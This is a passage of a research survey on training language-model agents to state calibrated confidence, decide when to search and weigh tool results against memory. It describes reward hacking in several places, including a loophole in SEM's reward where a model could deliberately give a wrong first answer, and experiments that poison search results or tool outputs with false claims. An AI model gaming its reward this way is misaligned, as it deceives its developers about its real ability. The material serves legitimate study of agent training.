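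A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the hedges are accurate. If a model repeats a misconception every time it is asked, it should sound certain by this measure.

Readers add another source of error. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's", 68% with "It is likely it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". But the rate was 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and only 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", though few writers would intend a difference. Most of the paper's figures are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the exact gaps may not mean much. A number avoids this ambiguity but sounds more precise than the model's self-knowledge usually is.

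Fine-tuning can make a model's stated confidence better match how consistently it answers a question. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) samples a model's answers, adds a hedge to each based on how much the answers vary, and trains the model on these hedged answers. The researchers report that this improves the match across several models and question sets without changing the answers themselves.

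### Hedging one claim at a time

Suppose a short biography makes ten claims. The model has a 95% chance of being right about eight of them and a 30% chance on the other two, a birthplace and a date. On average, 1.8 of the claims will be wrong, including 1.4 of the two weak ones. If the model flags those two, a reader who checks only them will catch more than three-quarters of the errors. If the model instead ends with "some of this information may be inaccurate", the reader doesn't know which claims to check, and checking two at random will catch a fifth of the errors. Because that caveat would be true of almost any biography the model could write, readers who see it under every answer soon have good reason to ignore it.

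A single number for the whole biography isn't much better. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 6%, and a reader who saw only that number might discard a text that is 82% correct.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* has the model state a confidence for each claim, then combines these confidences into one number for training. One version multiplies them, which would give 6% for the biography, and another takes the lowest, which would give 30%. The model can then be trained on a single grade for the whole response, but that grade doesn't identify which claim was wrong.

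*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) introduces CURE, a method that first trains the model to break its reasoning into individual claims and state its confidence in each. It then trains those confidences to match whether each claim is correct, and only after that trains the model to be more factual. In use, software can drop claims whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. Dropping a doubtful claim makes sense if nobody will check it. Otherwise, hedging keeps the true claims that a filter would remove. Losing true claims was the main drawback of the rewriting method that Becker and colleagues tested.

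### Confidence over many steps

An agent's task can fail at any step, so a user needs to know the chance that the whole run succeeded. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that multiplying the agent's confidence at each step gives a misleading estimate, because small errors compound. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success and the steps are independent, the run has a 35% chance. If the agent states 95% at each step, multiplying gives 60%.

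Steps usually aren't independent, either. Suppose an agent has to find a company's official records and then read off the founder's name. It picks the right company 80% of the time. It gets the second step right 95% of the time if it has the right company and 20% of the time if it doesn't, which is 80% overall. An agent that states 80% confidence for each step is perfectly calibrated on both, but multiplying the two gives 64%, while the true chance of getting both right is 76%. Dependence of this kind makes the product too low and overconfidence makes it too high, so the two errors cancel out only by chance.

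Judging confidence from the last step alone is even riskier. An agent that has picked the wrong company may find a founder's name stated plainly in that company's records and report it with 95% confidence. The last step seems certain because the agent made its mistake earlier and everything since has been consistent with it.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three ways to turn the confidences from the steps of a run into one number. For a common type of agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, the calibration error was 0.31 using the last step's confidence, 0.29 using the average and 0.26 using the lowest. The lowest should work best if one bad step can ruin a run, but an average error of 26 points is still very large.

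Another option is to learn the combination from experience. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses a proper scoring rule to train a separate function that predicts whether the task succeeded from the probabilities of everything the agent wrote during a run. The function can learn that early doubt matters more than late doubt, or that confidence tends to fall before a failure. But it needs many completed runs with known outcomes, which are slow and expensive to collect. And because the function is separate from the agent, the agent itself doesn't learn to stop and check the company before it goes on to the founder.

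## Teaching a model to use tools only when it needs them

An agent that can search can look up an answer when it is unsure. RL is good at teaching models to do this, but the simplest reward doesn't discourage them from searching more than they need to.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to write search queries in the middle of their reasoning. Each rollout received a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and the prompt allowed any number of searches. Across seven question sets, Qwen2.5-7B did 41% better on average with this training than with standard ways of adding search results to a prompt.

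This reward gives a right answer the same score whether the model searched three times or not at all. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time from memory and 82% of the time after a search. GRPO, which favors rollouts that score above their group's average, will push the model toward searching, even though it gains only one extra right answer for every fifty searches. On questions where searching doesn't help at all, the reward neither encourages nor discourages it, so a model that learned to search on harder questions may search on these too.

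*ADASEARCH* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a published Search-R1 model with 7 billion parameters searched on every question, including the 27.6% it could have answered from memory. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked at individual steps and found that a Search-R1 model could have answered without searching in 27.7% of its search steps. The model also made mistakes in 34% of the steps where it didn't search, so it searched both too much and too little. *SEM* (Sha, Cui and Wang, 2025) reports that a model trained in a similar way, when asked what 1 + 1 is, searched for the basic principle of addition and got back a rule from combinatorics.

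Needless calls also increase during training. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, tracked questions that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly early in training. Later, the model made more calls on these questions and got some wrong because of misleading search results. They describe this as RL blurring the model's knowledge boundary. But more calls can be an improvement. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), RL raised the average from below one call per attempt to about one, and accuracy on arithmetic puzzles also rose.

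### Charging for searches

The obvious remedy is to penalize each search. Hongru Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, introduced OTC, which gives a right answer less reward if the model made more tool calls than it needed. They report up to 68.3% fewer calls with comparable accuracy.

MASH, the method of Gul and colleagues, builds on OTC. The reward is correctness (1 or 0) multiplied by a search penalty between 0 and 1. The penalty depends on m, the number of searches in the rollout, and n, the number in the most economical correct rollout from the same group. The researchers tried three versions:

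- **OTC** multiplies the reward by cos(πm/(2m + c)) if n is zero, where c is the maximum number of searches, and by sin(πm/(m + n)) otherwise. A right answer without any search always earns 1.
- **Exponential decay** multiplies it by λ^(m − n), with λ set to 0.5 for Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, and 0.8 for questions that take several steps.
- **OTC-Strict** gives nothing for a right answer that used a search if n is zero, and otherwise works like OTC.

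If no rollout in the group succeeded without searching, a right answer after one search earns the full reward under all three versions. The search lowers the reward only when another rollout succeeded without one, so nobody has to label questions as known or unknown.

Gul and colleagues' proof about the best policy treats a policy's average reward on a question as a weighted average of its average rewards with no searches, one search, two searches and so on. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. Without a search there is no penalty, so the average reward equals the model's accuracy from memory. The best policy therefore answers from memory only when that accuracy exceeds the best average reward it could get by searching.

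The proof treats the penalty as fixed for a given question and rollout, but in training it also depends on the other rollouts in the group. Suppose searching once gives the right answer 60% of the time, and eight other rollouts answer from memory with accuracy p. The chance that none of the eight is right is (1 − p)⁸. Under OTC-Strict, the average reward for searching is therefore 0.6 × (1 − p)⁸, which falls below p once p exceeds about 0.16. The last column of the table gives this threshold for each penalty, using Natural Questions settings and a limit of five searches.

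| Penalty | Right after one search, when another rollout needed none | Right after two | Accuracy from memory above which answering directly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTC | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Exponential decay | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| OTC-Strict | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

In this example, OTC-Strict teaches a model to answer from memory, even though its answers are right one time in five from memory and would be right three times in five with a search. A designer who chose OTC-Strict only to reduce searches might not expect this loss of accuracy.

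The threshold also depends on how often the model already answers from memory. If fifteen other rollouts answer from memory instead of eight, the OTC-Strict threshold falls to 0.11, and if only one does, it rises to about 0.38. Every shift toward answering directly makes searching look worse, which can push a model into never searching. Always searching is also stable, because when every rollout searches, there is no evidence that a search was unnecessary, so the first search isn't penalized.

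### A varied start

Gul and colleagues address both habits with the short round of SFT before RL, using examples that contain a random number of searches. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote the examples, and software made it search the chosen number of times by inserting the marker that opens each query or answer.

After SFT alone, Qwen2.5-3B searched on 66% of the Natural Questions that the original model always got wrong and 65% of those the original model always got right. After RL with OTC-Strict, it searched on 85% of the first group and 19% of the second. The model therefore learned when to search almost entirely from RL.

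Without the varied start, OTC-Strict produced a model that never searched on HotpotQA and got 27.0% right. On Natural Questions, the model still learned to choose when to search, getting 52.4% right with an average of 0.49 searches per question. The varied start seems to matter most when a question takes several searches, since a model is unlikely to find a useful sequence of searches by chance.

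The next table compares the trained models. "RL, no search tool" shows what Qwen2.5-3B could do from memory after RL.

| Training | Natural Questions: right | Searches per question | HotpotQA: right | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, no search tool | 26.0% | 0 | 26.5% | 0 |
| Search-R1 | 57.3% | 1.0 | 56.3% | 3.0 |
| OTC | 58.9% | 1.0 | 44.8% | 0.81 |
| MASH, OTC penalty | 59.8% | 1.0 | 55.4% | 1.14 |
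| MASH, exponential decay | 54.4% | 0.65 | 53.8% | 1.07 |
| MASH, OTC-Strict | 56.4% | 0.64 | 53.3% | 1.10 |

On Natural Questions, the gentle OTC penalty had no effect, with or without the varied start, and the model searched once on every question. With OTC-Strict, MASH answered 36% of the questions from memory and got 57.4% of those right. Based on the accuracy of the model with no search tool, it would have got only about 26% right if it had answered a random 36% from memory. MASH therefore selected questions it was more likely to get right, although it may have done so partly by learning to recognize questions that are easy for any model.

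Whether searching less is worthwhile depends on how heavily each search is penalized. If a right answer earns one point, each search subtracts a tenth of a point and a wrong answer subtracts nothing, OTC-Strict and the OTC version of MASH both average 0.50 per question, and plain OTC averages 0.49. Gul and colleagues prefer a measure called tool productivity, which divides the credit for each right answer by one plus the number of searches. OTC-Strict scores 38.6 and plain OTC 29.5, but under this measure the first search halves the credit for a right answer, which is a steep penalty.

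The case for MASH is stronger on HotpotQA. Plain OTC searched exactly once on 80% of the questions and got 40% of those right. MASH with OTC-Strict searched once on 35% of questions and twice or more on 36%. It scored 3 points lower than Search-R1 with just over a third as many searches.

### Abstaining by removing the search tool

A model that searches only when it has low confidence in its memory can also be made to abstain. Gul and colleagues removed the search tool after training and counted any attempt to search as an abstention. They compared this with methods that train models specifically to abstain, including DPO and the Absolute and Multisample versions of SFT. The percentages of wrong answers and abstentions below are calculated from their published accuracy figures.

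| Method | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Abstained | HotpotQA: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASH, OTC-Strict | 20.9% | 15.5% | 63.6% | 17.3% | 11.6% | 71.1% |
| DPO | 22.3% | 17.4% | 60.3% | 19.9% | 17.6% | 62.5% |
| SFT, Absolute | 21.7% | 28.4% | 49.9% | 20.7% | 39.8% | 39.5% |
| SFT, Multisample | 14.7% | 12.1% | 73.2% | 12.9% | 11.1% | 76.0% |
| Prompt with five examples | 23.4% | 31.7% | 44.9% | 14.7% | 32.0% | 53.3% |

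MASH did about as well as DPO, which needed labels for what the model knew. MASH was more cautious, abstaining on 31% of the HotpotQA questions that the original model always got right, compared with 12% for DPO. After training on HotpotQA, MASH answered 30.5% of a separate set of trivia questions correctly from memory, compared with 41.6% for DPO. With its search tool turned back on, though, MASH answered 67.6% correctly.

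These abstentions have a serious limitation for risky uses. MASH's reward never penalizes a wrong answer, so the threshold for answering depends on how accurate the search was and how heavily it was penalized. If the search engine gives the right answer 60% of the time, no search penalty can raise that threshold above 60%. If a mistake loses three points, the model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure. Under that scoring, every method in the table would have done better by always abstaining.

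The method also requires a model that has learned to skip some searches. The OTC models that searched on every question in Natural Questions abstained on almost all of them once the tool was removed.

### When fewer calls mean worse answers

A penalty on tool calls can lead models to cut useful ones. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, OTC reduced Qwen3-4B's searches on multi-step questions from 3.16 to 2.06, but accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.3%. On questions that usually take one search, accuracy hardly changed.

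The problem also appears with other tools. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC's penalty lowered the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could run code to solve mathematics problems, in one case by 14.2%. AdaTIR's own method, which takes a problem's difficulty into account, raised accuracy by 6.6 points and cut tool calls by 44.4% on a set of competition problems.

Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, which usually means that a model has learned to score well without doing what its designers wanted. But some of this behavior is just the model responding to the penalty for searching. If a second search raises accuracy from 55% to 60% but reduces the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0.87, the model earns more reward on average by skipping it.

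The size of the penalty can't explain all of the lost accuracy, though. Lin, Chen and colleagues tried a mild penalty of 0.05 per search. With a penalty that small, a model should skip a search only if its memory is almost as reliable. Yet Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy was 33.2%, compared with 38.1% for Search-R1, because it hadn't learned which questions needed a search and stopped searching on many it couldn't answer from memory.

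Penalties can also make training less reliable. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that aggressive penalties can destabilize training, and that a fixed limit on tool calls cuts off valid attempts at hard problems. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that OTC's standard for an efficient rollout shifts as the model changes, and that an efficiency reward can give every rollout in a group the same score, which leaves GRPO without a training signal.

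### Rewarding a search that fails

*Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces IKEA, a method that adds a reward for searching when the answer is wrong. A right answer earns 1 plus a bonus that shrinks with each search. A wrong answer earns a very small bonus if the model searched and nothing if it didn't. When every rollout in a group is wrong, those that searched score slightly higher, so the model still learns to look up what it can't answer. In testing, the model had answered half of the training questions correctly at least once and had never got the other half right.

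Both parts of the reward mattered. Without any reward tied to searching, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 1.86 searches per question, compared with 1.07 for full IKEA, and was no more accurate. Without the small bonus for failed searches, it averaged 0.89 and accuracy fell from 48.4% to about 46%. (The paper gives 43.2%, but one of the eight results in that average appears to have a misplaced decimal point.)

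The smaller model, however, didn't learn when to search. On Natural Questions, it averaged 1.00 searches on the questions it had known beforehand and 1.02 on the others. IKEA only stopped it from searching repeatedly. The 7-billion-parameter version searched more on questions it hadn't known, averaging 0.89 searches compared with 0.59 on known questions in Natural Questions, and 1.20 compared with 0.60 in HotpotQA.

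β-GRPO, from Wu, Zhang and colleagues, rewards a right answer only if the model was also confident in its search queries. Every piece of text in a query must have had a probability above 0.4 when the model wrote it. Starting from a trained Search-R1 model with 3 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy to 34.4%, compared with 30.9% for the same extra training without the condition. Mistakes in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, but needless searches fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%. That makes sense, since a model can be confident about how to look up something it already knows.

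### Separating the decision from the answer

SEM makes the model give an answer before it can search. If the first answer is right, the model earns the reward only by stopping there. If the first answer is wrong, it has to search and earns the reward for its second answer.

The trained 7-billion-parameter model searched on 97.5% of HotpotQA questions and 1.8% of questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. Sha and colleagues take this as a sign that it recognizes when a search is useful. But they had trained it on a mixture of MMLU and multi-step trivia, so it could have produced the same result by learning that trivia questions need a search and exam questions don't. If it had learned which questions it could answer from memory, it should have answered more HotpotQA questions without searching. In Gul and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, answered a quarter of those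 questions correctly from memory.

SEM's reward also has a loophole. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time from memory and 60% of the time after a search. If it gives its best answer from memory and stops, its average reward is 0.5. If it gives its best answer and then searches, its average reward is only 0.3, because searching after a right answer gets no reward. But if it deliberately gives a wrong first answer and then searches, its average reward is 0.6. Sha and colleagues don't report that their models did this, but a model trained for longer could learn to.

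AdaSearch avoids the loophole by teaching the decision as a separate task. In the first stage, the model practices answering from memory and answering with search under two different prompts, with a plain right-or-wrong reward for both. AdaSearch then tests the model on each training question from memory and labels the question "yes" if the model succeeds at least half the time. In the second stage, RL rewards the model for reasoning about whether it knows the answer and predicting the label. In use, the model makes this prediction first, and software then gives it the matching memory or search prompt.

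For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, AdaSearch reached an average accuracy of 36.0%, about 2 points below Search-R1 and 3 above the fixed penalty. The paper also scores how well each model decides when to skip a search. The score combines the share of unsearched questions that the model could answer from memory and the share of questions answerable from memory that it left unsearched. AdaSearch scored 54, the fixed penalty 47 and Search-R1 0.1. By the paper's formula, a model that never searches would score about 36, although the paper lists 23. AdaSearch therefore chooses when to search better than a model that never searches, but its advantage is smaller than the comparison with Search-R1 suggests.

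An explicit decision is also easier to check. If AdaSearch skips a search and gets the answer wrong, a developer can read the reasons it wrote for skipping the search. Those reasons may not be the real cause of the decision, but a model trained with a search penalty doesn't write any.

### Comparing attempts with and without tools

AKBE, from Chen and colleagues, tests what the model knows throughout training. For every question, the model makes its usual rollouts with the search tool and another eight without it. The results decide which rollout the model should imitate:

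- If it succeeded only with the tool, it imitates the correct rollout with the fewest calls.
- If it succeeded both ways, or only without the tool, it imitates a correct rollout without the tool.
- If it failed both ways, it imitates nothing and learns only from the ordinary reward.

This imitation gets a small weight alongside GRPO, and the reward has no search penalty. On multi-step questions, Qwen3-4B's searches fell from 3.16 to 2.60 and accuracy rose from 45.4% to 46.8%. Training was also 15% faster on average, because attempts without a tool are quick and attempts with one became shorter.

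The examples with necessary searches were essential. When the researchers removed them, the number of searches fell to 2.15, but accuracy dropped to 43.6%, below ordinary GRPO. Sun and colleagues' supervised recipe had also mixed direct answers with tool calls, but it did not choose the most economical attempt.

AKBE uses a low standard for deciding what the model knows, since one correct answer in eight attempts is enough. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of passing, and the model will then practice answering it from memory. This may be why accuracy fell sharply when the researchers gave the imitation more weight.

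In both studies, the better version was the one whose labels matched the model being trained, although the studies seem to disagree about when to test the model. Chen and colleagues got worse results with labels from a finished model than with labels updated at every step. They had applied the finished model's labels to a weaker model at the start of its training, which encouraged it to answer questions it hadn't yet learned to answer. Lin, Chen and colleagues got better results with AdaSearch by finishing the first stage before labeling anything, and they applied the labels to the same model that produced them.

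### Credit for each call

Search-R1 and the penalty methods usually give one reward to the whole rollout. If a model makes a useful search, misreads the result and still reaches the right answer, training reinforces both the search and the misreading. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) presents CARL, which assigns credit to each part of the rollout separately.

It uses a critic, an addition to the model that reads the text so far and predicts the chance that the final answer will be right. The rollout has natural dividing points where the model finishes a query, finishes its notes on the results and gives its answer. The credit for each part is the change in the critic's prediction:

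1. The critic starts at 0.3. The model searches, and the results raise the prediction to 0.7, so the query gets +0.4.
2. The model takes poor notes, and the prediction falls to 0.5. The notes get −0.2.
3. The answer is right, so the outcome is 1 and the answer gets +0.5.

The credits add up to 0.7, the difference between the outcome and the first prediction. The numbers are made up, but the rule is CARL's. If the model already knows the answer, the prediction starts high and a search barely changes it, so the search gets almost no credit.

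The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and looked at questions that the original model had answered from memory at least once in five attempts. CARL used a tool on 38.6% of them, and Search-R1 on 82.6%. CARL also got more of them right, 87.0% compared with 77.2%. On questions the original model couldn't answer, CARL used a tool 97.8% of the time, so it hadn't simply stopped searching.

CARL differs from Search-R1 in several other ways, such as replacing search results with the model's own notes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate credit. Another test, with a 3-billion-parameter model, changed only how credit was assigned, letting the final outcome count toward the credit for every part. Average accuracy over five sets of questions fell from 48.0% to 40.9%, which is good evidence that separate credit helps.

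It is less clear why CARL searches so selectively, because its reward includes no penalty for searching. The model probably learned to skip needless searches because they lowered accuracy. An untrained model told always to use tools got only 72.4% of the known questions right, and misleading results would lower the critic's prediction and give the search negative credit. If this explanation is right, a better search engine would weaken the pressure to skip needless searches. A developer who wants to limit them might then have to add a search penalty to CARL's reward as well.

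### From small models to frontier agents

The models trained in these experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, and most have 3 to 8 billion. Nearly all the questions have short answers, and the usual tool is a search engine over a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The basic problem should carry over to larger models, since a reward that ignores tool calls doesn't discourage needless ones, whatever the model's size. Stronger models can also search on the wrong questions, as GPT-5.5 did in Wu, Lee and colleagues' test, and a simple penalty on the number of calls wouldn't fix that.

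The remedies' effect on much larger models is harder to predict. IKEA taught the 7-billion-parameter model to distinguish known from unknown questions but not the 3-billion one, which suggests that larger models may learn the distinction more easily. But CARL's advantage in accuracy over Search-R1 fell from 10.6 points at the smaller size to 6.7 at the larger. Two sizes are too few to project either trend to models many times larger.

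Better tools may make selective searching harder to teach. Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always returned the right answer. Within 50 training steps, every model learned to ask the helper every time, even under OTC-Strict, although the best policy would still have been to answer known questions from memory. Models easily discover the habit of asking when it always works. Frontier agents' search engines are far from perfect, but they are better than those in most of these experiments. When Kumar and colleagues gave their trained 7-billion-parameter model a commercial search engine, its accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 30.4% to 45.0%. A penalty tuned with a weak search engine could therefore fail when the agent uses a better one.

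Penalizing the total number of tool calls also makes less sense on longer tasks. An agent repairing a program may need to read dozens of files and run the same test many times, and a test that passes as expected is still worth running. Giving credit for individual calls suits such work better. But CARL's critic has to predict partway through a task whether the agent will succeed, and it learns from a clear judgment of success or failure at the end. Both the prediction and the judgment are harder to make for a week of programming than for a trivia question.

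Models also often need to search because the world has changed, and fixed reference answers don't account for this. A model that correctly remembers who runs a company can earn the full reward for answering from memory throughout training, then confidently give the same name after that person has left.

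## Deciding whether to trust what a tool returns

After calling a tool, an agent has to decide whether to use the result, set it aside or look further. The best choice depends on what, if anything, is wrong with the result.

| What the tool returned | What a well-calibrated agent does | Evidence it can use |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer, with enough support | Uses it, even if it remembered something else | The source's record, agreement with independent sources |
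| Relevant text that doesn't settle the question | Searches for the missing part, fills it in from memory if sure of it, or abstains | Whether every step of the answer has support |
| A wrong answer | Weighs it against memory and checks further | Its prior confidence, the source, independent sources |
| An answer that used to be right | Looks for a newer source | The page's date, today's date, how often such facts change |
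| A faulty result with no error message | Works the answer out another way | A rough estimate, the expected size, sign or format |

The agent has to work out which row applies, which is easier when the tool returns an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tests agents with timeouts, missing tools, renamed inputs and wrong values that look normal. It also cites earlier findings that agents are worse at catching errors that come without a message.

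### A confident memory and a reliable source

Suppose a model is 90% sure that an airport opened in 1962, and a source that is right 95% of the time gives 1964. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that no other year is possible. The chance that the memory is right and the source wrong is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The chance that the memory is wrong and the source right is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The probability of 1964 is therefore

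0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045) = 0.68

The agent should now favor the source, but with much less confidence than the source would deserve on its own. If a mistake loses three points, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.75, so the agent should check again, or abstain if it can't.

The same calculation is easier to extend to more sources if it uses odds. The odds from memory are 9 to 1 for 1962, and the odds from the source are 19 to 1 for 1964, so the combined odds are 19 to 9 for 1964. A second, independent source that also gives 1964 multiplies those odds by 19, raising the probability to 98%. If the second page copied the first, the probability stays at 68%. An agent that mistook eight copies for independent sources would put the odds at almost 2 billion to 1.

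How much the model should trust a source also depends on how plausible the source's answer is. If the source gave 1864, decades before the first powered flight, the model might have assigned that year a prior probability of one in a million. After evidence of the same strength, 1962 would still be more than 40,000 times as likely as 1864.

All of this depends on the model's 90% confidence being accurate. If the model is right only 60% of the time at that confidence level, the probability that 1964 is correct is 93%, and further checking would waste time.

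### ClashEval

Early studies seemed to disagree about whether models follow their memory or the text when the two conflict. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, but followed the text 96% of the time when it was fluent and written to support the false answer. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

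*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied how wrong the text was. It gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, each with a document containing the answer, and then altered that answer. The altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times as much. A name like Bob Green might change slightly, to "Rob Greene", or absurdly, to "Blob Lawnface".

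GPT-4o and Claude Opus were much better at accepting corrections from a document than at rejecting its errors. When the document was right and their memory was wrong, both stuck with their memory only 4% of the time. When their memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

The models did respond to how plausible the text was. GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted 45 mg from an altered document but rejected 300 mg. Confidence also had an effect, though often a weak one. For each 10-point rise in the probability a model gave its answer from memory, it followed the text 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. At the low end of that range, a model that gave its answer a 90% probability would follow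 the text only 8 points less often than one that gave it 10%.

Wu, Wu and Zou used this confidence to choose between the model's remembered answer and its answer with the document. They ranked its confidence in the remembered answer against its confidence in all its remembered answers, ranked the answer with the document against the other answers given with documents, and kept whichever ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Since the test gives equal weight to wrong documents and wrong memories, the published scores imply that GPT-4o followed wrong documents 21% of the time instead of 61%, but ignored right ones 17% of the time instead of 4%. At those rates, the method would lower accuracy if wrong documents caused fewer than about a quarter of the conflicts, and a good search engine could plausibly keep them below that level.

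### Current models

Newer models still adopt many false results. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on web search while a helper model rewrote the results to support a false answer. When the false answer was plausible, such as the former chancellor Olaf Scholz for a question about Germany's current one, the models gave it 68% of the time. They gave it 37% of the time when it was an invented name or absurd number, and 13% of the time when it was unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the chancellor. On questions they could answer correctly without searching, they still gave the plausible false answer 56% of the time.

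The researchers also tested four stronger models on 90 of the questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the plausible false answer 49% to 59% of the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they adopted it 33% to 40% of the time.

These figures partly overstate the models' mistakes. The helper removed the true answer from everything the agent could find, so several pages might agree on a plausible falsehood and another search would confirm it. An agent that took the pages for independent sources could be right to believe them, especially if the fact might have changed since its training. But the models also gave up correct answers 54% of the time on facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after searching.

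Misplaced trust in a tool is harder to justify in an arithmetic test where the models could solve 85% of the problems unaided. They then wrote code for the same problems, and software changed the numbers the code printed. On problems they could solve alone, the models reported the altered number 34% of the time. Trusting a computer over mental arithmetic is usually sensible, since real code executors hardly ever misprint a number. But the models also accepted about a quarter of the results that were wrong by a factor of two or more, which a rough estimate should have exposed.

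When Qwen3-235B reported an altered number in thinking mode, its reasoning mentioned some conflict 96% of the time and contained the right number 64% of the time, but only 7% of those answers warned the user. Six models adopted altered numbers 40% of the time when their own code printed them, compared with 2% when the user supplied them. However, the models also had no code to run in the user-supplied condition.

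Other tools have the same weakness. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), data-analysis agents completed 92–99% of their tasks when their tools returned accurate results, but 59–67% when some results were wrong with no error message.

### Eight copies of one claim

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested whether repetition misleads search agents, using questions that take several steps to answer from a copy of Wikipedia. They left the passage with the right answer in place and added eight short passages that repeated one false claim in different words. The added passages overturned 58–73% of the answers the agents had previously got right.

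The agents failed mainly because they never saw the right passage. The false copies filled the top search results, and the agents stopped searching once a passage stated an answer. Three agents that were examined more closely retrieved the right passage in 53–72% of attempts with one false copy and 20–31% with eight. Eight copies misled them in 25–34% of the attempts that retrieved the right passage, about as often as a single copy did, but in 70–85% of the attempts that didn't. The questions on which agents found the passage may have been easier, but the gap is large enough to suggest that better searching would help more than better judgment about the results already found.

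### Text that doesn't contain the answer

A search can also return accurate, relevant text that doesn't answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Sufficient text can still be false, so checking for sufficiency doesn't protect an agent from the errors in ClashEval.

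Adding retrieved text made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is desirable, because the text answers many of the questions. But when the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Relevant text seems to have made them more willing to answer, whether or not it helped.

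Models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions for which the text was insufficient, by filling gaps from memory, working out what an ambiguous question meant or guessing between a few options. Always abstaining on these questions would therefore be too strict. Joren and colleagues instead used both a label for whether the text was sufficient and the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. This raised accuracy on the answered questions by up to 10 points compared with using confidence alone, but made no difference for one model on the hardest set.

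Agents that search repeatedly can also keep looking, but they often stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study in which search agents trained with RL answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of attempts.

### A reward for giving up after a failed search

The usual right-or-wrong reward encourages this, since an agent whose searches have failed loses nothing by inventing an answer. The method in *To Answer or to Abstain*, called AWA-RL, also pays the agent for abstaining. Before an adjustment during training, that payment is

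r = 1 − p^γ

Here p is the share of attempts in which a saved version of the model, using search, answered the question correctly, with a minimum of 0.05. The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and lowering it makes abstaining less attractive. If p is 0.3, abstaining earns 0.7 when γ is 1 and 0.21 when γ is 0.2. Answering earns 0.3 on average, so the agent should abstain in the first case and answer in the second. The break-even value of p is 0.5 when γ is 1 and about 0.25 when γ is 0.2. The adjustment lowers r when the model abstains more often than expected and raises it when the model abstains less often.

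The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first on examples of searching and then with RL. The table gives averages over three sets of multi-step questions. The last two columns show the score per 100 questions if a wrong answer loses 1 point and if it loses 3.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 11.6 | −75.6 |
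| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 21.5 | −33.1 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% | 29.3 | 2.7 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 25.0 | −30.8 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 29.9 | −1.9 |

With γ at 0.2, AWA-RL removed more than a third of the wrong answers and lowered the share of questions answered correctly by only 2.3 points. That share was about 4 points higher than with a fixed reward of 0.2, and the number of errors was nearly the same. This version of AWA-RL is the paper's preferred one because it scores highest on a measure that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy on answered ones, at 0.585 compared with 0.556 without a reward for abstaining. But when mistakes have serious consequences, a fixed reward of 0.8 does slightly better than any version of AWA-RL.

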